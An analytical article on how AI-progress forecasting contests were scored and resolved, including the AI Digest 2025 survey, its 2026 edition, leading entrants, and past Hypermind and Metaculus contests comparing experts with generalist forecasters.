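Organisers must also handle entries that don't fit a bell curve. An interval from 25% to 65% around a median of 40% is lopsided, so it needs a lopsided distribution. Revenue can't be negative, and people usually think about its growth in multiples, so it makes sense to fit the bell curve to the logarithm of revenue. On that scale, half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median.

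Missing intervals are a bigger problem. On RE-Bench, 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid interval, and on revenue only 111 of 317 did. The organisers must either assign an interval to everyone else or score their medians in some other way. In the example, an entrant who gave only "40%" would score −3.38 with an assigned interval of 30 points and −2.30 with one of 10 points. Most entrants' scores may therefore have depended partly on an assumption about their confidence.

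### Deciding the answers

Resolving a benchmark question requires deciding which results count, because companies test their systems in different ways. A model will score higher with the best of 128 attempts at a problem than with a single attempt. Binksmith and colleagues allowed repeated attempts on RE-Bench, as long as the total cost was no higher than paying a person for the same result. On SWE-bench Verified they accepted only single attempts, because a working programmer can't check a solution against the benchmark's hidden tests. They therefore excluded o3's reported 71.7%, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's table nevertheless gives 71.7% as the starting point after o3.

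The cost rule is harder to apply than it sounds. The 2026 survey's version appears in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, one of several markets that copy the survey's questions on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems that would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 to have people solve, and an AI solves six. The cheapest six cost $210. For each of the four unsolved problems, the organisers add $60, the highest cost among those six. The AI's score counts if its computing cost no more than the resulting $450. Both the human cost and the AI's cost may be estimates. When the organisers added o3's 24% to the FrontierMath question, they marked it as unconfirmed because they had to guess what the run had cost.

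Traders also argued about whose test results should count. In a Manifold market on FrontierMath, one person asked whether Epoch AI's public leaderboard would settle the question. Another replied that AI Digest would decide, and that Epoch AI's set-up might produce lower scores than a model's developer could get. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests. o3's highest score in those tests was about 18.7%, while OpenAI had reported roughly 24%. Entrants who started from 24% were therefore using a result from OpenAI's testing to predict one from Epoch AI's.

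Two other benchmark answers came from incomplete tests. The RE-Bench question specified all seven original tasks, but the 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. Binksmith and colleagues specified the original 40 tasks for the Cybench question, but Anthropic set up only 39, as Cotra points out. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. If the missing task counted as a failure, the score would be 80%. The difference didn't affect traders, because Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* grouped all results from 30 to 34 solved tasks in one band.

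The OSWorld question was harder to resolve. The benchmark's developers keep updating it, and in July 2025 they changed most of its tasks. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live web pages. A score from December 2025 is therefore not strictly comparable with the 24.5% that entrants saw. After Epoch AI published its analysis, the answer changed from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so its error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The revised figure also put the best AI just above the 72.4% that computer-science students had achieved on the original tasks. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which relied on AI Digest for its answer, paid people who bet on 70% to 80%. Under the earlier figure, it would have paid those who bet on 60% to 70%.

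Two of the questions about OpenAI's ratings were easy to settle because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy under its original scale. In April 2025 the company replaced that scale with one that had no persuasion category and covered biological and chemical capabilities in place of CBRN. In their May update, Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule both remaining questions ambiguous.

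They kept to that for persuasion but eventually ruled Yes on CBRN. Under the old scale, a model reached High if it gave someone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this standard. The ruling is defensible, but the original question asked what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI no longer used the category. An entrant who gave the median forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 from a Yes and 0.09 from a No. An ambiguous ruling would have removed the question from scoring.

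The organisers also had to use judgement on the two questions about AI's wider effects. After the survey opened, xAI bought the social network X, so they had to estimate how much of the combined company's revenue came from AI. The Gallup answer of 0.625% is an average that depends on which months are included, and Cotra gives the figure for December alone as 1%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of these rulings and also chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This keeps him from gaining publicly from a ruling that favours his own forecast, but the rulings still weren't independent, because several of his colleagues competed under their own names. There is no sign that he favoured them. A contest with more at stake could give the rulings to someone with no connection to the entrants.

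### The 2026 edition

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with entries closing on 25 January. The AI Futures Project says the survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work. All questions are again optional. The project published its announcement before entries closed, so it reports aggregate forecasts only for 2025. The matching Manifold markets give some idea of what people expected, though traders can keep changing their bets after the survey closes.

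The software-engineering question now uses METR's time horizon instead of SWE-bench Verified. An AI system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system completes about half the time. Entrants forecast how many months the record takes to double. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* describes the calculation, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against release date for the models that set a record in the preceding twelve months. The doubling time is ln(2) divided by the slope of the line. Using several models makes the result less sensitive to one unusual measurement.

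Replacing SWE-bench Verified was a good decision. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said that it was no longer a useful measure of progress because models had seen some of the solutions in training and some of the tests rejected correct answers. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog adds that, according to METR, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests. Faulty tests may also have affected the 2025 contest. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and so doubted that faulty problems had held the best score down to about 80%. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, and those faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Some people who forecast too high a score may therefore have judged the models correctly but underestimated how many tests were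 faulty.

In May 2026 METR said that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of the tasks are long enough. The record at the start of the year, according to Cotra, was 4 hours 49 minutes. It would reach 16 hours by the end of December if it doubled about every seven months, and any faster growth would take it beyond the range that METR can measure well. In one snapshot of the Manifold market, traders gave only a 5% chance to a doubling time longer than seven months, so they thought it very likely that the result would be hard to measure.

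The survey's rules allow for some of this. If METR releases a clear successor to its tasks, the organisers will use the new version, and Lifland has the final say. If METR stopped publishing, the organisers could still fit the line to earlier models. One trader calculated that this would give 3.7 months if Claude Opus 4.6 were the last model measured, but that figure would not reflect progress during the rest of 2026. Improved tasks can also distort the trend. Another trader noted that METR had revised its late-2025 figures upwards, which makes growth during 2026 look slower than it was.

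A higher success rate would keep the measure usable for longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a question on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and the record was only 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

The general-capability question is easier to settle. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks when the survey opened. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. Cotra gives the record at the start of 2026 as 154. In April, traders considered 170 to 175 the most likely range for the year-end result, and by September Epoch AI had the best model at 167. The question's weakness is that Epoch AI may change how it calculates the index, in which case the organisers can adjust the new scores to match the old ones or rule the question ambiguous.

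Revenue also remains measurable, although the figures come largely from press reports. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. For public opinion, the organisers will use a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and subtract the percentage who say "drawbacks" from the percentage who say "benefits". The latest result when the survey opened was −11 points, according to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. The organisers will accept either of two wordings of the poll question, and will rule the forecasting question ambiguous if YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year.

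Uplift, or how much AI speeds up programmers, is probably the hardest to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites estimates ranging from about 1.04 times to 4 times, so the ruling will depend heavily on which estimate the organisers choose.

### How other open contests differ

Some open contests are much smaller. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, runs an open survey of AI forecasts on his own website. Metaculus, by contrast, has a permanent platform with its own scoring system, and it hosted a copy of the AI Digest questions. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had only three to five forecasters on each question at an early stage.

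The main difference is that forecasters on Metaculus can keep updating their predictions, whereas the survey's entries were final once it closed. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) stayed open until the end of the year, and by June its 11 forecasters had a median of 72.3%, compared with the survey's 60%. On revenue, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a late estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters, nearly double the survey's median. The Metaculus forecasters drew on months of news in both cases that survey entrants hadn't seen.

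Metaculus's peer score takes timing into account. It compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else who answered the question, as in the example above, and averages the difference over the whole time the question is open. On a question open for a calendar year, someone who is 0.5 ahead of the others for the first six months and level with them afterwards has an average lead of 0.25. Someone who joins in December with an excellent forecast gets credit for only one month. This rewards people who are right early, but also people who have time to keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus can also score everyone's forecasts at a single moment, which for the OSWorld question was 9 December 2024, five days after it opened.

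Contests with a fixed entry window test how well people can forecast a year ahead, while those that allow continuous updating test how well people follow the news. Specialists could plausibly do better at one and generalists at the other. Only weeks after publishing her forecasts for 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. A contest with a fixed entry window, like AI Digest's, would not have let her revise them.

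Some Metaculus tournaments offer prizes, which can change how people forecast. One contest for forecasting bots had a $30,000 prize pool. Forecasters can also copy each other when forecasts are public, so in that contest Metaculus hid the professional human forecasters' answers to keep the bots from using them. The 2026 contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten also hides the crowd's forecast at first, and people may enter bots alongside their own forecasts.

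## Who placed highly in the 2025 AI forecasting survey?

Published accounts of the 2025 survey name five people who finished in the top tenth of its 413 ranked entrants. All five work on AI, and at least four of them forecast its progress professionally. Ajeya Cotra came 3rd and Peter Wildeford 14th, according to Epoch AI. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the AI Futures Project, where all three work. Neither organisation names the other 16 people in the top 20, including those who came first and second. Entrants could stay anonymous. Eli Lifland, who ran the scoring, did so and may be one of the 16.

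Most of the survey's 421 respondents also had some experience in AI, though few had more than five years of it. Half thought that high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, would probably exist by 2030, and 90% thought it would probably exist by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI says this combination of views is fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

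How people heard about the survey helps explain this. In the survey's last week, Vollmer posted a call for entries, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* (2025), on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He asked readers to pass it on to any "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers" they knew. The organisers describe no similar effort to recruit superforecasters in their account of the publicity.

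### Experts, forecasters or both?

Wildeford most clearly fits both labels, domain expert and generalist forecaster. Epoch AI calls him a "regular top forecaster", and Binksmith and colleagues list him among notable AI researchers, so a study could credit his 14th place to either group.

Cotra, who researches AI forecasting for a living, had less of a public record as a forecaster. In her review of her 2025 forecasts, published on Planned Obsolescence, she says she had not registered clear predictions in previous years, so she couldn't tell whether she was really making an error she suspected. Her third place therefore came from knowledge of the field and long practice at thinking about its future.

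Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo work for an organisation that mainly forecasts AI progress. Their forecasting practice is therefore mostly on one subject, which makes them closer to domain experts than to generalists. None of the published accounts identifies any of the five as a superforecaster, as Good Judgment defines the term.

These five names are also a poor guide to the rest of the top 41. Epoch AI named Cotra and Wildeford as examples of entrants with serious credentials, and the AI Futures Project was reporting on its colleagues. Both organisations could have left out a graduate student or retired superforecaster who ranked among them.

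### What later entrants knew

Two-thirds of the ranked entrants submitted their forecasts after OpenAI announced o3, so they could take its reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified into account.

The news sharply raised the FrontierMath forecasts. Epoch AI puts the median among early entrants "around 30%" below the final result, which must mean percentage points because o3's score had already passed that median. The typical forecast therefore rose from roughly 10% before the announcement to roughly 50% after it.

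The AI Futures Project's ranks for its staff show how much timing mattered for the leaderboard as a whole, and they make it possible to work out some of the other ranks too:

| Entrant | Rank among all 413 | Entered | Rank among people who entered in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | Before o3 | 1st or 2nd of 138 |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | After o3 | 8th of 275 |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | After o3 | 12th of 275 |
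| Thomas Larsen | 16th | After o3 | 14th of 275 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | Before o3 | 8th of 138 |

Vollmer was 10th overall and 8th among later entrants, so two early entrants finished above him. One was Cotra, who entered on 13 December. Larsen was 16th overall and 14th among later entrants, so no early entrant finished between him and Vollmer. Wildeford, who was 14th overall, must therefore have entered after the announcement. This assumes that both organisations used the same version of the leaderboard, which the later correction to the OSWorld answer may have changed slightly.

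Early entrants made up a third of the field but only two of the top 16 and eight of the top 41. If timing made no difference, those numbers would have been about five and 14, and eight or fewer early entrants would have made the top 41 by chance less than 5% of the time. The o3 announcement is the obvious explanation, but people who entered in January also had several more weeks of other news and may have differed from early entrants in other ways.

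Kokotajlo's result looks much better when he is compared with others who entered early. He finished 25 places behind Larsen, but he was in the top 6% of early entrants, while Larsen was in the top 5% of later ones. Cotra's third place is also more impressive, because all but one of the others near the top had seen o3's results.

The announcement generally raised later entrants' forecasts, which helped on benchmarks where they would otherwise have been too cautious but hurt where they were already too optimistic. It probably hurt on SWE-bench Verified, where the final score was lower than most people expected.

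Even people who knew a benchmark well could read too much into o3. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, and the employee who wrote its analysis had predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. He also thought 75% was reasonable. Roughly a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that could handle the first two levels would score about 75%. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump and that the levels are an unreliable guide to which problems AI can solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics.

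### How accurate was the typical forecast?

A high rank only means that someone did better than the other entrants, so it matters how good those entrants were. The table compares the median forecast with the result for each question. For the seven questions that asked for a number, the last column gives the share of entrants' 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
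|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| OpenAI cybersecurity rating: Medium or higher? | 60% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI autonomy rating: Medium or higher? | 65% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI CBRN rating: High or higher? | 30% chance | Yes | |
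| OpenAI persuasion rating: High or higher? | 40% chance | No ruling | |
| Combined annualised revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although on FrontierMath this was because early and late forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. On Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Entrants had been shown a best score of 35% and expected it to rise to 62%, but it rose to 82%.

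A few dozen people explained their forecasts in writing, and Epoch AI used these explanations to look for the causes of the errors. On Cybench, some entrants stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions sounds dangerous and would attract scrutiny. Knowledge of the technology would not have helped much in judging how companies would behave.

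The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, though the reasons for it seemed just as sensible. Entrants argued that programming suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were training their models specifically to do well on this benchmark. Others pointed out that benchmark scores often climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI agrees with most of these arguments and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't reach 90%. Its own tests suggest that the forecast was demanding. All the models it had tried solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to score 88%.

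Forecasters disagreed about what made OSWorld tasks hard. Those who predicted high scores thought companies could fix most failures with more engineering, while those who predicted low scores thought the tasks depended on understanding images of the screen, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI considers the second view overstated because a system can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. Few forecasters knew this at the time.

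#### Revenue, risk and public opinion

The revenue forecast was off by almost half. Confusion between annualised revenue and total revenue for the year probably explains little of the error. Epoch AI checked 33 of the entrants' written explanations and found that nine clearly used the right measure, two clearly used the wrong one and 22 were too vague to tell.

The outdated starting figure explains more of the underestimate, but not all of it. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times. Entrants could also have used OpenAI's own forecast of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025. The survey page gave that forecast and noted that annualised revenue at the end of the year would have to be higher. The median was only $4.4 billion above OpenAI's forecast, and that $4.4 billion had to cover both OpenAI's further growth and the other two companies.

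Entrants made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting far more concern about technology than there was. The median forecast of 2% was almost 1.4 percentage points too high, while a forecast of no change from about 0.4% would have missed by around 0.2 points. At 2%, technology would have ranked with crime, education and race relations in Gallup's April 2025 figures. Some of the few people who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number, but it also sees a hint that technologists overestimate how much their subject matters to other people.

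The median forecasts on OpenAI's risk ratings had an average Brier score of 0.258 across the three questions that the organisers settled. Someone who said 50% every time would have done slightly better, with 0.25. But almost two-thirds of the median's total score comes from the disputed CBRN question, and the average without it is 0.14, so the result is weak evidence that entrants judged the risks badly.

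Many entrants doubted that AI would help experts devise a truly new kind of biological or chemical threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the High rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and entrants underestimated this possibility. Epoch AI says superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in a separate study, so neither background seems to have prevented it.

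#### How well did entrants judge their own uncertainty?

On three of the five benchmarks, more than 80% of the intervals contained the result, so forecasters were slightly too cautious. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because the part of Epoch AI's analysis that reports it still gives the earlier result of 66.3%. Any interval that ended between 66.3% and the newer result of 72.6% would have contained only the earlier one.

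Entrants were badly overconfident only on the revenue question, where more than 40% of their intervals missed the result, about twice as many as expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Their intervals on the public-opinion question missed less often, even though the median forecast was more than three times the result, which suggests that many entrants knew they were guessing.

These figures cover only the minority of entrants who gave intervals, and those entrants may have been better at judging their uncertainty than the rest.

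### What a third-place entry looked like

Cotra placed third, though by her own account she was wrong about a lot. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She did fine on the OpenAI ratings but overestimated public concern about technology.

Her worst error was on revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. The organisers' figure was $30.5 billion by the time of her review. The outdated starting figure may explain nearly half of this error, but her rivals had the same figure, and her forecast was $1 billion closer than the median forecast.

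In 2025, Cotra overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated AI's commercial success. She notes that people usually warn forecasters about the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be in practice, which she had suspected herself of making in earlier years.

The available scores for individual questions don't show where she gained her lead. She may have been closer on the questions where entrants' scores differed most, or she may have chosen her intervals well enough to avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes. An entrant could rank much higher just by avoiding terrible forecasts, since the worst scores were much further from zero than the best.

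The AI Futures Project says its staff did particularly well, compared with other entrants, on public opinion and on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. In his call for entries, Vollmer had written that Cybench might plausibly reach its maximum before OpenAI's board approved a higher cybersecurity rating. OpenAI raised the rating within months, well before Cybench scores reached their peak for the year, but he was right to expect rapid progress on the benchmark. The staff's success on public opinion is harder to credit to technical knowledge. They did well by expecting less change than other entrants did, a caution people usually associate with good generalist forecasters.

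They did worst on questions about programming and AI research. Vollmer's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Kokotajlo and Larsen expected too much progress on RE-Bench. The AI Futures Project had made a similar error in *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might develop. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. These forecasters follow AI research closely but overestimated progress on the tasks closest to their main interest.

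Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have so far erred in the other direction, by being too low. In January she expected the longest METR time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that she would now guess a year-end time horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

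She also came to doubt her prediction that AI would be unable to produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she first decided the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it. This is weak evidence of where she will rank, because the year isn't over and her rivals may have made the same errors. But it shows that she doesn't consistently expect too much or too little from AI, so readers can't adjust her forecasts for a consistent bias.

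### Did any group do better than the others?

The organisers and Epoch AI have published only one comparison of accuracy between groups, which divides entrants by how soon they expected high-level machine intelligence. On the five benchmark questions, entrants who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and the rest had a mean of 0.059. The groups' median scores were also close, at 0.023 and 0.088 respectively.

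The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.09 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for people with short timelines or a larger one for people with long timelines.

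People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This helped them on questions where progress was fast and hurt them where it was slower than expected, so people with short and long timelines could have similar total scores despite disagreeing about most of the answers.

The two groups had similar scores, and people who expected high-level machine intelligence later forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. This counts against concluding that the world is on track for it in 2030, which the AI Futures Project suggests would be a naive reading, based on entrants being about right on benchmarks and having a median timeline of 2030. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still think that the results are little help in predicting when AI will be able to replace human workers. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder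 of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AI is decades away from being able to do so. They differ importantly in how informative they think benchmarks are. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company have to work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

Neither the organisers nor Epoch AI has published a comparison of accuracy by AI experience. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues published charts that split entrants by years of experience, but these show each group's forecasts, not its scores. The organisers have both the scores and the answers about experience, so they could still make the comparison.

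Such a comparison would be even less precise than the comparison of timelines, because only about 60 entrants reported more than five years in AI. It would also have to separate early from late entrants, in case experienced people were more likely to enter before o3.

It would not settle how experts compare with generalist forecasters either, because the survey didn't ask about forecasting experience. An entrant with no AI background could be a superforecaster or someone who had never made a forecast before. Telling them apart would require matching named entrants with their records in other contests, which would leave out everyone who chose to stay anonymous.

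## How have public forecasting platforms done on AI questions?

Forecasters on public platforms have tended to underestimate how fast AI benchmark scores would rise, and their record on AI is worse than on most other subjects. These platforms attract mainly generalists, so the results suggest that general forecasting skill may not carry over fully to AI. The results are weaker evidence that experts would have done better, because few experts made numerical forecasts on the same questions.

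### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, the platform that had hosted Sell and colleagues' disease contest. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark tests robustness, meaning how well a system classifies CIFAR-10 pictures that have been subtly altered to fool it.

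| Benchmark and deadline | Forecast made | Hypermind forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness, June 2022 | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 2021 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

In the first year, forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks and overestimated it on robustness. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Two or more misses would have had about a 5% chance if the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, but the questions weren't independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

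The large miss on MATH in 2022 also depended on timing. On 30 June, the day of the deadline, Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the miss on the 2021 forecast for 2023, when the crowd expected 21% and the best score was 69.6%.

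Steinhardt reviewed the contest in 2022 and 2023, and his second review covers only MATH and MMLU. The original forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, and Minerva nearly reached that score three years early. By 2025 the best systems were scoring more than 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the benchmark. This isn't an official result for the contest, but the forecast was almost certainly far too low.

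#### Why were the forecasts so far off?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. The $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark covered all four years, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per deadline. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast could be, which would have made some forecasters look more confident than they were.

Eli Lifland, a participant who later ran the AI Digest survey, described how the limit affected his forecasts. It constrained him on MMLU, where he thought there was a 40% chance that his interval would otherwise have contained the result. On MATH, he hadn't used the full width allowed. He would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, but he was 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

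Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They used software without Hypermind's limits, and gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026. Low pay and a poor interface therefore can't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt later wrote that the Hypermind forecasters didn't seem especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough, but that the AI-focused forecasters he consulted were surprised too.

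A reader of his first review suggested that forecasters could have checked how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release, which would have needed little technical knowledge. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried to build systems for MATH by 2021, so forecasters had good reason to give a wide range. The reader admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, but skilled generalists are supposed to look up similar cases, and these forecasters don't seem to have done so enough.

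Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off. He had been surprised in 2021 by how much progress the crowd expected, and he believed he expected faster progress than the typical researcher did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt recognised that this evidence is weak, since the researchers hadn't recorded any forecasts.

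### Did experts do better the following year?

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and a year later he compared them with those of other groups. He ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. Experts now appeared to have done better than most generalists, the reverse of his impression in 2022.

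The comparison uses only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected a little more progress than he did on both, and he judged that it did slightly better overall. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was far too low, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information and could have read his predictions. On MATH, Hypermind arguably did best of the three, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

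Steinhardt noticed at the time that Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for the following year, 72.5%, was lower than researchers could probably have reached with known methods. He estimated that combining the strengths of two existing language models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. His estimate shows how technical knowledge can help, because someone extending a line through past scores would not have found that figure.

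He also checked whether his forecasts were right for the right reasons. On MMLU, he had expected most of the improvement to come from larger models, and it did. On MATH, he had identified most of the causes of progress but had forgotten that new models would also train on more data.

The rules about eligible results mattered here too. The paper behind the 69.6% score on MATH also described a method that scored about 10 points higher but used training data the rules didn't allow. In August 2023, other researchers reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, but this came after the deadline, and the question also ruled out calculators. A forecaster could have been right about what AI systems would be able to do and still have missed the official result by more than 10 points.

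#### The comparison with superforecasters

Steinhardt's evidence about superforecasters is more indirect. The tournament's organisers had asked for forecasts of scores in 2024 and 2030, so in mid-2023 he had no results to check them against. Instead, he used the Metaculus crowd's latest forecast for 2024 to calculate the probability of a score above each group's 95th percentile. A perfectly calibrated group would see such scores 5% of the time. The probability was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts.

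Both groups therefore looked too cautious about progress, and the superforecasters more so. But this test treated the Metaculus crowd's forecasts as correct, so it can't show that the crowd was better than the tournament's forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's short-term forecasts against real outcomes, which is a much better test.

The experts may have done better partly because they heard about a new result sooner. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, apparently because many of them hadn't taken into account Minerva's score of 50.3%, which Google announced close to the forecast deadline. Hearing news early is a benefit of working in a field, but it is different from understanding where the field is going.

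The groups also influenced each other. At least one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's review as a warning not to underestimate progress again, so some later-stage forecasts drew on an expert's published views.

Private information caused another complication. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some readers argued that forecasters should use inside information because it would make the crowd more accurate, while others replied that this would break a promise of confidentiality. A contest will understate how much experts know if the best-informed ones skip the questions they know most about, but if they answer, their scores will partly reflect confidential information.

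Steinhardt suggested two reasons why experts had done better than he expected. Those who choose to publish forecasts may be unusually good at forecasting, and people think more carefully when they have to write down a number than when they talk casually. He became more optimistic that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives.

### Metaculus on a wider range of AI questions

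Two or four benchmarks are too few to show whether forecasters generally underestimate progress. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded Steinhardt's contest, commissioned a much larger set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, the resulting tournament ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with a $50,000 prize pool.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and an analyst at the foundation studied how well Metaculus's combined forecasts had done. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers in particular fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. The analyst stressed that the conclusions were personal and that nobody else had thoroughly checked them.

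The analyst checked for bias by finding where each result fell in the forecasters' predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the results were consistent with this pattern, so there was no sign that Metaculus forecasters expected too much or too little progress overall.

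The categories had different errors, however, which partly cancelled out:

| Type of question | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too little progress |
| Computing hardware | Too much progress |
| Number of research papers | Too much growth |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much growth, but consistent with no bias |

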